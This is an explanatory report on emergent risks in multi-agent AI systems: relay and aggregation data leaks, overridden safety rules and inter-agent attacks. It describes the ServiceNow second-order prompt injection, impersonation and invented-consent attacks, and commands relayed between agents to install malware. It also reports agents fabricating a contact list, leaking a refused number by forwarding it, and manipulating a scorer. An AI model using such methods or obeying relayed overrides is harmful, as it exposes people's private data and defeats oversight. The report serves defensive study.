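# Emergent risks when AI agents interact: indirect data access, overridden safety rules and coordinated capability

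## What changes when AI agents can send messages to one another?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in a loop, using tools such as file access, a web browser or an e-mail account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool and observes the result, then starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Each agent works for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow.

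Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or what information it has. Several copies of the same model count as several agents, because each runs with its own context (the text available to the model) and so can behave differently. Such a group may reach data, break rules or finish tasks even when its members could not or would not do so alone. This risk became real in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that should have run in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised forum, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026).

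### Permissions and safety rules

Permissions and safety rules limit what an agent does in different ways. A permission is a right to read certain data or use a certain tool, and software outside the model enforces it. If an agent has no permission to open a folder, the attempt fails, whatever text the model produces. A safety rule is a limit that the model itself has to follow, either because a developer trained it to or because someone wrote the rule into its instructions. If the model ignores the rule, the action goes ahead.

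Anthropic writes in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. Denying a whole tool by name removes it from the model's context, so the model can no longer call it. Deny rules also take precedence over allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broader deny rule.

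A deny rule for a particular command matches the command's text, and Anthropic warns that it does not cover every way of running the same program. For a firm boundary, it recommends sandboxing, which restricts file and network access however the command is written.

Permissions of this kind have a larger gap, which matters more once agents can exchange messages. They control which agent may access which resource, but not what the agent does with the contents afterwards. An agent that may read a file and send messages can therefore put the file's contents in a message without violating any permission. Unless somebody has built a separate check on what the messages contain, the only safeguard against this is a safety rule.

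### How agents reach one another

The simplest arrangement is a hierarchy, in which an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that report back to it. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes sub-agents that do a side task in their own context and return a summary to the conversation that started them. The product it describes also has an experimental feature for teams, in which a lead agent assigns the work, but teammates also message each other directly and can share a task list. No teammate has assigned authority over another. The two designs overlap somewhat, since sub-agents can also message each other if the main agent named them when it started them.

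In the first week of August 2026, Anthropic added messaging between a user's separate Claude Code sessions. One session can send another text, such as a warning that a change has broken something the other depends on, without the user asking it to. The safeguards Anthropic describes mix the two kinds of limit. The limits on permissions are enforced by software. Each session keeps its own permissions, and if acting on a message requires one that the receiving session lacks, the user sees the usual prompt. The message cannot serve as the user's answer to that prompt.

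Other limits are instructions to the model. Anthropic tells it never to ask another session for an action that its own session has blocked, and never to change its configuration because another session asked. Suppose session A is blocked from an action that session B is already allowed to take. If A asks B to take it anyway, B needs no new permission, so a permission prompt may not appear. The design is careful, but preventing this still depends on A's model following its instructions.

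Agents can also influence each other without sending any message. Any place where one agent writes and another later reads is a channel, such as a shared folder, a memory store, a forum, or a cache (a store of recent results kept for reuse). Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of these agents were organising an event, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

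Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that in mid-2026 few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Many firms ran several agents, but these mostly interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents. Models may also not be ready for more extensive connections. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat another agent like a tool, with a defined input and output, but have trouble when they must treat it as a long-lived peer with its own goals.

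### A map of what can go wrong

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, classifies failures by whether the agents share an objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. The report demonstrates it with two models fine-tuned on different driving conventions, one American (pull over to the right for an ambulance) and one Indian (pull over to the left). Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the fine-tuning. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that all of them could have improved on, as when they exhaust a shared resource. In a benchmark of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits, even the most advanced language models kept the resource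 from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, typically in markets, between sellers who should be competing.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that make these three failure modes more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. The last two bear most directly on agents that exchange messages. Emergent agency means that goals or capabilities appear in the group as a whole even though each agent is innocuous. In one hypothetical case from the report, moderation bots on a social network are each assigned to raise engagement or filter content, and together they shift users' political views. Multi-agent security covers threats that exist because many agents interact, such as piecing together sensitive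 information from several sources, each with only limited access.

The three failure modes fit the problem of messaging agents rather loosely. For example, an agent might look up a confidential fact because a colleague's agent asked for it. The problem here is unwanted helpfulness between agents that are supposed to help each other. It is not miscoordination, because the agents coordinated well, or conflict, because they work for the same employer, and it does not much resemble collusion between competitors. The two risk factors describe it better than any of the failure modes.

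### What "emergent" means

Papers on this subject use "emergent" loosely. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) applies "emergent systemic risk" to any collective property that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, reduces safety, reliability or accountability, and cannot be revealed by evaluating a single model. This broad definition includes a group of agents that merely becomes less reliable as its members exchange messages.

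Under a narrower definition that is easier to test, an outcome is emergent if the group produces it and no member would produce it alone with the same permissions and instructions. Researchers can check this by running each agent alone on the task, with nothing else changed. If one of them still leaks the file, the leak was that agent's failure and had little to do with the group.

Hammond and colleagues are stricter in one respect, distinguishing emergence from "mere accumulations", where a group only adds up what its members bring. In February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models. The narrow definition counts accumulation as emergence whenever no single member would have achieved the result alone. This seems more useful for safety, because a firm that has lost its personnel data has little reason to care whether its agents had become a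 higher-level agent or had simply pooled what they had.

One of the best-known results comes from a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues recount. An adversary divided malicious tasks between two models, a highly capable one with strict safeguards and a weaker one with fewer. Each model alone succeeded at generating vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The result shows that safeguards on each model can fail to prevent misuse of the two together. It is not evidence that agents would do anything similar on their own, because the harmful purpose came from the person who split the tasks.

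Infobae reports a study by Anthropic and MATS, a research programme, that gave twelve simulated business and software tasks to single agents and to teams, with no attacker involved. In one task, a bank wanted ideas for raising its margins on new loans. The single agent recognised that the most profitable approach was predatory lending, refused it, and proposed financial-health programmes instead. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business performance. The team designed a staged campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas, and scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business performance. The researchers attributed the difference to the division of labour. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, focused only on that job, and agents that did not consider ethics ignored e-mails from those that raised it.

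The study comes close to meeting the narrow definition because it includes a single agent for comparison. It may not fully meet the definition, because agents with specialised roles presumably work from narrower instructions than an agent that handles the whole assignment, so both the number of agents and their instructions changed. The effect also depends on the model. The gap in ethics was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. The AI Village episode is weaker evidence because it had no comparison run and began with one agent's ordinary error, which the group plausibly prolonged to four days.

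A third kind of case falls between these two, in which one agent attacks another but no person does. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how language models can be manipulated, then instructed it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when the prompt indicated that another language model would do the scoring, and in none with a human scorer. Nobody had asked it to manipulate the scorer, though the idea came from its training documents.

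Failures can also emerge without an attacker. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates the risks of one agent with tools from those that arise between agents, and argues that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective dynamics. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of agents that competed for resources, passed work down a line or made decisions collectively, and found that they reproduced familiar failures of human societies without being instructed to. A firm can try to keep hostile text and hostile agents out of its system, but this does not address failures that arise without them.

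### Three agents in one firm

To see how failures can arise, suppose a firm runs three agents. A help-desk agent, H, reads support tickets and can message other agents. A records agent, R, reads personnel files, and a mail agent, M, sends mail outside the firm. Help-desk agents, at least, are already in use, and Reid and colleagues mention products that sort tickets, reset passwords and arrange access. The firm's policy is that H must not see personnel files and that personnel data must not leave the firm.

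| Agent | What its permissions allow | What only a safety rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| H (help desk) | Reading tickets, messaging R and M | Getting personnel data from other agents |
| R (records) | Reading personnel files, replying to messages | Passing personnel data to H |
| M (mail) | Sending mail outside the firm, replying to messages | Mailing personnel data to outsiders |

The only part of this policy that software enforces is that H cannot open the files. The rest depends on how three language models respond to the messages they receive. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes almost the same case with a person in H's place. An employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent with access to show everyone's salary, and the agent does so. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf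 of a requester who lacks them.

The policy can fail in three ways without any agent exceeding its permissions. The first is indirect data access, in which H asks R about an employee and R, which is allowed to read the file, includes the answer in its reply. The second is an overridden safety rule. For example, M refuses to mail a personnel record to an outsider, but sends it after another agent writes that management has approved an exception. In the third, the agents combine their capabilities. H takes an outsider's request and address from a ticket, R supplies the facts and M sends the mail, so the three together release data that none of them could or would have sent out alone.

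## How can an agent learn what it has no permission to read?

The help-desk agent H cannot open a personnel file, but it can learn what is in one through relay or aggregation. In relay, R tells H what is in the file. In aggregation, H collects facts that other agents may freely give out and works out the protected fact from them. The difference matters for prevention because a relay always includes at least one answer that an agent should have withheld, while aggregation may include none.

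### The confused deputy

The classic account of this kind of failure long predates language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. One of its programs, a compiler, turned a programmer's text into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write there, found that it did, and let the debugging output replace the billing records.

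No line of code was obviously at fault. Hardy considers having the compiler check file names, but rejects the idea because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there could be legitimate. He attributes the problem to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to keep the two apart. His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user who wanted output in the billing file would have had to supply a capability for it, and this user had none. Some recent designs for AI agents revive the idea by attaching the requester's rights to the request.

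R is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's example, although Hardy's user destroyed data without reading any. When R opens a file for H, the file system checks only R's permissions.

The compiler took a file name in a fixed slot, so an engineer could at least list the places where a user's input led to a write. R is a language model that takes requests in free text, so nobody can list in advance all the ways H might ask for the data. H can ask for the whole file, a summary, or a draft letter that mentions somebody's salary, or ask whether that person earns more than 60,000.

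Unlike the compiler, R also decides whether to answer, so it can notice that a help desk shouldn't be asking about salaries and refuse. But whether H gets the data then depends on how a model responds to the wording of the request, and R usually can't check the reason H gives.

### The reachability rule

Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguish two ways a user can receive information without an initial right to it. In a de jure transfer, the user acquires the authority to read the information. In a de facto transfer, the user receives the information, usually as a copy, without any change to the permission table.

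The Take-Grant model gave exact conditions under which a user could obtain the authority to read a file. Bishop and Snyder pointed out that a user who cannot obtain that authority may still be able to get the file's contents. Bishop (1994) later argued in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that information flow is in many ways the more important question, because many security policies aim to stop the unauthorised release of information, not just the illicit acquisition of access rights.

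For agents that exchange messages, the idea of de facto transfer comes down to a simple rule. Agent a can come to know datum d if a chain of agents, each willing to answer the next, links a holder of d to a. To apply it, start with the agents whose permissions let them read d and add every agent that one of them would answer. Repeat until the set stops growing:

K₀ = the agents with permission to read d

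Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ plus every agent that some member of Kₜ would answer about d

With n agents, the set stops growing after at most n − 1 rounds, and every agent in it can come to know d. "Answering" must include volunteering the information or leaving it where the other agent can read it, such as in a shared folder.

In the example firm, K₀ contains only R. If R would answer H, K₁ contains R and H. If H would put the facts into a request to M, K₂ also contains M, which can send mail to anyone. The software checks each of these steps.

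| Step | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H asks R about an employee | May H message R? | Yes |
| R opens the file | May R read personnel files? | Yes |
| R replies with the contents | May R reply to messages? | Yes |
| H passes the contents and an address to M | May H message M? | Yes |
| M mails them to an outsider | May M send mail outside the firm? | Yes |

All five checks pass because none of them tests where the text in a message came from. The file system's log looks normal too. It shows that R opened a personnel file, which is R's job, and that H never accessed one.

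The firm could cut the link between H and R, but H may need it. For instance, a help desk might have to confirm that someone still works at the firm before resetting their password. So the firm keeps the link and relies on R to tell proper questions from improper ones.

This makes the rule hard to apply, because an administrator can look up who may message whom but not who would answer whom. The cautious approach is to treat every possible message as a possible answer, but in most firms that would put nearly every agent in the set. A more realistic approach gives each link a probability. If H needs an intermediary, and each of two agents would pass on the fact 30% of the time, the chain works only 9% of the time. Repeated requests make a leak more likely. If R refuses 95% of improper requests and H makes twenty of them, the chance of at least one answer is about 64%, assuming the refusals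 are independent. They probably are not fully independent, but a low leak rate per request still gives limited protection when an agent can keep asking.

### Agent discovery in ServiceNow

The best-documented relay in a commercial product involves Now Assist, the AI agent platform from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for support tickets. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested the platform, and The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025) covered his findings that November.

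Now Assist has a feature called agent discovery. When an agent cannot finish a task alone, the platform searches for another that can help, even if nobody has put the two into a common workflow. This depends on three settings:

- The language model behind the agents has to support discovery. Both of the models on offer did.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. The platform grouped agents automatically when an administrator deployed them to the same chat channel.
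- Each agent has to be marked as discoverable, which happened by default on publication.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He also created a user with few privileges, who could open tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets. This is a prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads as part of its work functions as a command. It was "second-order" because the text sat in stored data until an agent working for somebody else read it. Unusually, the agent that read the text recruited a more powerful agent to carry out the instructions.

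When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to e-mail data out of the system.

The permission checks passed because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. Here that was the administrator, but the request came from the user who wrote the ticket. As with Hardy's compiler, the authority came from one person and the instructions from another. If the request had run with the ticket author's privileges, the attempt to read the restricted ticket would have failed.

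ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company did not plan to change the product. Costello largely agreed about where the fault lay, telling reporters that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". But a system can still fail when every component does what its programmers intended, as happened at Tymshare.

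AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. It also recommends leaving off a setting, disabled by default in ServiceNow, that forces agents with any autonomous tool to use all their tools without approval. Finally, it recommends splitting agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot find one that edits records. Under the reachability rule, separate teams remove links, and approval puts a person on a link. Costello expects separation to limit the damage but not to prevent every attack.

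All of this took place in a test deployment. AppOmni reports no victim and does not give the number of attempts, so the case shows that the leak was possible under default settings but not how reliable it was. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this problem.

### When one agent sets out to get another's data

In the ServiceNow test, a person wrote the instructions that caused the leak. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) gave the attacker's job to an agent. Each simulation has three agents. The first shares private information with the second, and the third has instructions to get that information from the second. They communicate through imitation versions of applications such as Gmail and Messenger. A leak counts only if the second agent sends the information.

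Zhang and Yang created 100 scenarios and ran each ten times. The agent holding the data had instructions to "maintain highest privacy standards", and the attacker asked in fairly plain terms. Depending on the models, between 19.2% and 42.7% of runs leaked something. The choice of model mattered more for the agent holding the data than for the attacker. With the same attacker, the leak rate was 42.4% when the small GPT-4.1 nano held the data and 19.2% when the full GPT-4.1 did. For the example firm, this suggests that the choice of model matters more for R than for H.

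They then took five scenarios that had barely leaked before and had another model improve the two sides in turn. It rewrote the attacker's instructions after studying failed attempts, then rewrote the defender's. They scored the results by leak velocity, which is 100% if everything leaks in the defender's first action, lower if it leaks later, and zero if nothing leaks.

Velocity rose from 3.4% to 76.0% once the attacker began inventing consent and urgency. Requiring the data subject to confirm consent reduced it to 2.5%, but it rose again to 42.2% when the attacker switched to impersonating the data subject. A step-by-step procedure for verifying identity then reduced it to 7.1%, and the search found no effective attack against that procedure.

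The final defence also worked on the original 100 scenarios, keeping velocity below 5% against versions of the strongest attack. But it depends on the model's ability to follow a long procedure. When Qwen3-32B held the data, the final defence did slightly worse than the simpler one before it (11.6% compared with 9.4%). The five scenarios had looked nearly safe when the attacker asked directly, so testing only direct requests would have badly overestimated their safety.

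Zhang and Yang also ran a small trial outside the simulation, in which GPT-5.1 operated a real Outlook account through a browser. The impersonation attack obtained a mental-health diagnosis in three of five attempts. In those three, the agent accepted obviously spoofed messages as consent.

Five attempts can show that something happens, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often. More importantly, every attacker in the study had been told to attack, so the results indicate how well an agent resists a determined colleague, not how often a help-desk agent would attack in ordinary use. The agents also represented different people, which gave the defender some reason to be suspicious. Agents working for the same employer might trust each other more.

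### When agents simply share too much

An agent can learn private information without looking for it, because another agent trying to help may include more in a message than the recipient needs. Researchers who measure this oversharing mostly rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the information was first shared. For example, a patient's medical data may go to a doctor but should not reach a loan officer.

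*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 4,410 conversations between two cooperating agents. The study used ten invented people, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and 49 tasks such as negotiating with a landlord or writing to an employer. GPT-5 labelled which facts were appropriate for each task. Seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families played the agent whose user's privacy was at stake.

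Over six turns, the models disclosed roughly 1% to 5% of the facts they should have withheld. Models that shared more of the required facts also leaked more, and none combined high completeness with low leakage. Qwen3-4B-Thinking shared 41% of the facts the tasks required and 4.0% of those they did not, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 26% and 0.9%. An instruction to respect contextual integrity reduced leakage by about 61% on average, with almost no loss of completeness, although the Llama and Qwen3-8B models improved only slightly. An instruction that stressed completing the task raised leakage by 39%.

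Sharma and colleagues also report that leakage grows up to threefold when a conversation lasts six turns instead of one. The threefold increase comes from one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, tested without a privacy instruction. Llama 3.1 8B leaked about 1.4 times as much in the longer conversations, and Qwen3-8B-Thinking did not leak more. Within the six-turn conversations, leakage per turn peaked in the first or second turn and then declined for almost every model. Longer conversations are therefore a risk for some models, but it is too early to generalize. All the models are fairly small, and the results may not carry over to the larger models that firms would buy access to.

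*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to the example firm, in which several employees share one system of agents. In its 265 scenarios, every fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which users may know it. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the colleague has a medical appointment. Every task can be solved correctly without violating anyone's privacy.

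Even so, the best models that Gupta and colleagues tested did not reliably filter out inappropriate facts or keep them from unauthorised users. Giving each user a separate agent with only that user's data reduced violations considerably, but largely because the agents then shared less of everything, including what the task needed. Agents were also more likely to pass on an inappropriate fact if it seemed relevant to the task. This is a problem for a firm that relies on R's judgement, since the improper requests that matter will often look relevant. However, some of the model errors may be debatable, because human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels for who may see a fact in only 80.6% of cases.

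*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The models completed the scenarios both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three. In 68.8% of the 4,979 valid runs, the messages between the two agents included at least one field that the task did not require. Such fields appeared in 27.2% of the final outputs, compared with 43.2% when a single agent did everything.

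Dividing the work therefore reduced leaks in the final output, while more data moved around inside the system. In 41.7% of runs, checking only the final output would have missed a leak. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps, leaking in 17.2% of outputs and 76.8% of internal messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least between agents, at 28.1%, and Mistral Large most, at 96.2%.

Half of the scenarios involved no attack, and data leaked between agents about as often in these (69.3%) as in those with a strong attacker (66.3%). This suggests that ordinary over-sharing is the main cause. In a separate test of four popular frameworks for building agents, also without attacks, the leak rate was only 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the absence of attackers, but that cannot be right, because the earlier scenarios without attacks had a rate of 69.3%. The rate evidently depends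 heavily on the tasks and set-up, so the 68.8% figure can't be generalised to all multi-agent systems.

The benchmark counts it as a leak when a coordinator forwards a patient's full record to a worker that only needs the name, even if the worker belongs to the same hospital and the data goes no further. Privacy laws such as the GDPR require organisations to limit internal sharing, so this is reasonable to measure. But the benchmark measures exposure, and most of these runs did not deliver data to anyone outside the system. The models are also a few generations old.

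Sharma and colleagues' 1% to 5% is the share of facts that leaked, while El Yagoubi and colleagues' 68.8% is the share of runs in which at least one field leaked, so the two results do not contradict each other. With 26 fields off limits, a leak rate of 4.4% per field would affect 68.8% of runs if fields leaked independently. They probably do not leak independently, because agents tend to forward whole records at once, so the true share of fields leaked may well be higher. Still, the calculation shows how a model that withholds nearly every fact can leak at least one in most of its tasks.

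A filter on final outputs removed 98% of the leaks there but had no effect on messages between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a prototype that filtered those messages in the same way and tested it on 120 scenarios. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents no longer received data they legitimately needed.

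### Aggregation

Filtering of this kind looks for protected facts in messages, so it fails if no message contains one. Suppose the example firm adds a budget agent and a planning agent. Both may give out team totals, but neither may reveal an individual's salary. H asks the budget agent what a team of eight costs and learns that the salaries total 640,000. H then asks the planning agent what the same team cost before its newest member joined, learns that the other seven salaries total 565,000, and subtracts to find that the newcomer earns 75,000.

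Both agents followed the rule. A stricter rule, such as refusing totals for fewer than five people, would not have helped, because the two totals cover eight and seven people. Rounding to the nearest 50,000 would have helped, because the answers would have been 650,000 and 550,000, and the difference of 100,000 would have been misleading. But totals rounded that coarsely are not much use for a budget.

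Using two agents adds to the problem because each sees only one harmless question, while a single agent that received both might have noticed what they had in common. If H can already read last year's total in a report, it needs to ask only one question and does not need the second agent.

The reachability rule needs an extension to cover this, because neither agent has to hold the protected fact d. Agent a can also come to know d if it can reach every fact in a set from which d follows. In principle, a firm could list all such sets and make sure that no agent can collect a complete one, but the list would have to account for everything an agent might already know, which nobody can write down.

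Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether models notice when an attacker could combine their answers to infer something private. They built 119 scenarios in which each defending agent holds a table that is harmless by itself. In one, the tables link customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to health conditions through insurance claims. An attacker who combines them can infer that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart. The scenarios also include harmless questions that require combining tables in the same way, so a defender that refuses everything does badly.

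Qwen3-32B was always the attacker. When defenders reasoned step by step about each request but had no further help, Qwen3-32B stopped the attacker from reaching the secret in 31.1% of sensitive cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.1% and GPT-5 in 70.5%. Patil and colleagues tried several ways to improve on this:

| Defence | Secret protected: Qwen3 / Gemini / GPT-5 | Harmless question answered: Qwen3 / Gemini / GPT-5 |
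|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 34.1% / 70.5% | 68.9% / 65.9% / 63.6% |
| Estimating what the questioner already knows | 88.8% / 96.6% / 94.2% | 57.1% / 52.9% / 61.6% |
| Sharing histories and voting | 86.5% / 89.9% / 88.0% | 70.2% / 69.7% / 66.3% |

In the voting defence, the defenders see each other's exchanges with the questioner, and any one of them can block an answer. Voting protects slightly less well than estimating the questioner's knowledge, but it answers clearly more harmless questions. Patil and colleagues also paired each sensitive question with a harmless one and counted how often a defence handled both correctly. The best result, Gemini with voting, was 61.8% of pairs.

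Stronger models appear to make better use of context. When GPT-5 received a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past queries, its protection rate rose from 70.5% to 92.1% without any voting. The same information raised Gemini's rate only from 34.1% to 39.1%, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with it.

The leak rates are closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario. It never had to work out which facts to combine or which agents had them. A real agent would have to discover this or come across it by chance during its work.

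The protection rates are probably also optimistic, because all the better defences start from a list of sensitive combinations of data. The researchers could supply this list because they had designed the secrets. For a firm, most of the difficulty would be anticipating the combinations, for example that a shopping history and an insurance record together reveal a health worry.

Agents can also reveal private information in pieces to an observer who never sends them a message. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests this with a research agent that reads private documents and searches the public web. An outside observer sees only the web queries and tries to answer private questions from them. One query might name a company and a metric, and a later one might contain a figure from a private document. In Patil and colleagues' scenarios, each defending agent receives a question that it can refuse. The research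 agent receives no such question, so it would have to notice for itself that its next search would give the observer the last piece needed to infer something private.

The voting defence also has a drawback, because a defender can't judge whether an answer is safe without knowing what the others have already told the questioner. The defenders' shared record therefore contains the fragments that the firm wanted to keep apart, and any agent that can read it can combine them almost as easily as the attacker.

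## Why would one agent set aside a safety rule because another told it to?

In the example firm, only a safety rule keeps the mail agent M from sending a personnel record to an outsider. An override instruction, a message that gets M to drop the rule, is therefore enough to release the record. The message could come from an attacker, or from the help-desk agent H trying only to close a ticket.

### Orders, false claims and arguments

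Suppose M has refused once and then receives a second message, which could be an order from an orchestrator that assigns M's work. The orchestrator has authority over what M sends and when, but the firm never gave it authority to suspend the rule on personnel data. To respond correctly, M has to know the limits of the orchestrator's authority.

H could also claim authority it doesn't have, for example by saying that the head of personnel has approved an exception. It might do this without meaning to deceive, because it misread a ticket or repeated what another agent told it. M has to ask the head of personnel or look for the approval in a record that H cannot edit, because M can't tell whether the claim is true by rereading the message.

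Persuasion doesn't rely on authority. H might argue that the outsider is the employee's lawyer, that a deadline expires tonight, and that nobody meant the rule to cover such a case. Some of this may be true, and an agent that ignored every such argument would be bad at its job. M can still refuse to set aside a few rules, whatever the argument, but it will then sometimes hold back a letter that it should have sent.

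Real messages often combine the three, but the distinction still helps when reading the experiments. Some results look like obedience to another agent even though that agent gave no order, and in some of these the agent that seemed to obey didn't change its mind either.

### Why a model might comply

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The software marks which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these parts different weight, but no software enforces that weighting. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, call this weakness structural and doubt that anyone can fix it like an ordinary bug. Their claim that instructions and data are fundamentally indistinguishable to a model seems too strong, since an agent in their study refused more than 14 variations of a request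 disguised as a system command.

Training also pushes models to be helpful, and the most obvious way to help is to do what the latest message asks. In one case from the study, an agent named Ash had published researchers' names without their consent. A researcher rejected each attempt to make amends, and Ash kept offering more until it agreed to leave the server. Shapira and colleagues suspect that Ash could be pushed this far because it was trained to respond to people's distress. The researcher was human, but another agent could have written the same messages.

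A sub-agent's normal job is to do what another agent asks. If it questioned every assignment, the system would hardly work. It also tends to see little beyond its own assignment, so it may not know where the request came from or what its result is for.

A request from another agent can also look as if someone has already approved it. When an orchestrator tells M to send a file, M might assume that the orchestrator checked whether the file may leave the firm, while the orchestrator might have assumed that M would check. In that case, the rule is never applied, even though neither agent decided to break it.

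A request that one agent refused can also come back in different words. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes how a sub-agent that reads hostile material can become a confused deputy, passing on an attacker's request as its own report. The next agent then sees only the output of an agent it trusts. Rewording can work even without an intermediary. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an e-mail, but forwarded the whole e-mail, including the number, when the stranger asked for it.

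### What developers say should happen

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. In the 2025 editions, tool outputs, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions they contain as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

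This helps only if H's message reaches M as a tool output, which M doesn't have to obey. But the software that connects agents often puts an orchestrator's assignment where a user's request would normally go, which gives the assignment a user's authority. Whoever connects the agents therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much one agent must defer to another.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models deals with other agents more directly. It allows an agent to be one of Claude's principals, a term used so far only for people and organisations. Claude should then treat that agent as it would a human in the same role. It should treat instructions from any other agent as information rather than as orders. If an agent relays an approval that it could not have given itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself,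 and authority cannot grow as it passes down a chain.

By this standard, H's statement in the example firm that the head of personnel has approved an exception is a report, so M should confirm it before sending anything. However, these documents are themselves safety rules, which M might also set aside. They describe what a developer is training for, and whether M behaves that way has to be tested. For permission prompts in Claude Code, software also enforces the rule.

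### Do models trust a peer more than a person?

The current version of *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 18 models tested carried out a harmful command from another agent. The 18 included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models. The command installed malware that gave an outsider control of the machine, which in these tests was an isolated virtual computer.

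Lupinacci and colleagues tried three routes. They sent the command directly to an agent that could operate a computer's command line. They hid it in a document that such an agent consulted while answering an innocent question. Finally, they had one agent read the tampered document and pass the command to a second agent, which ran it. The first version of the paper reported much lower rates than the current one:

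| | Sent directly | Hidden in a document | Passed on by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: share of 17 models that complied | 41.2% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| Current version: share of 18 models that complied at least once | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Current version: share of individual prompts that worked | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |

The versions differ mainly in how hard the researchers tried to make the models comply. The first used one command in one wording. The second used six combinations of command and wording on each route, and counted a model as vulnerable if it complied even once in up to 18 runs. A model that complied only 10% of the time would have about an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 independent runs. "Every model complied" therefore means only that each model complied at least once.

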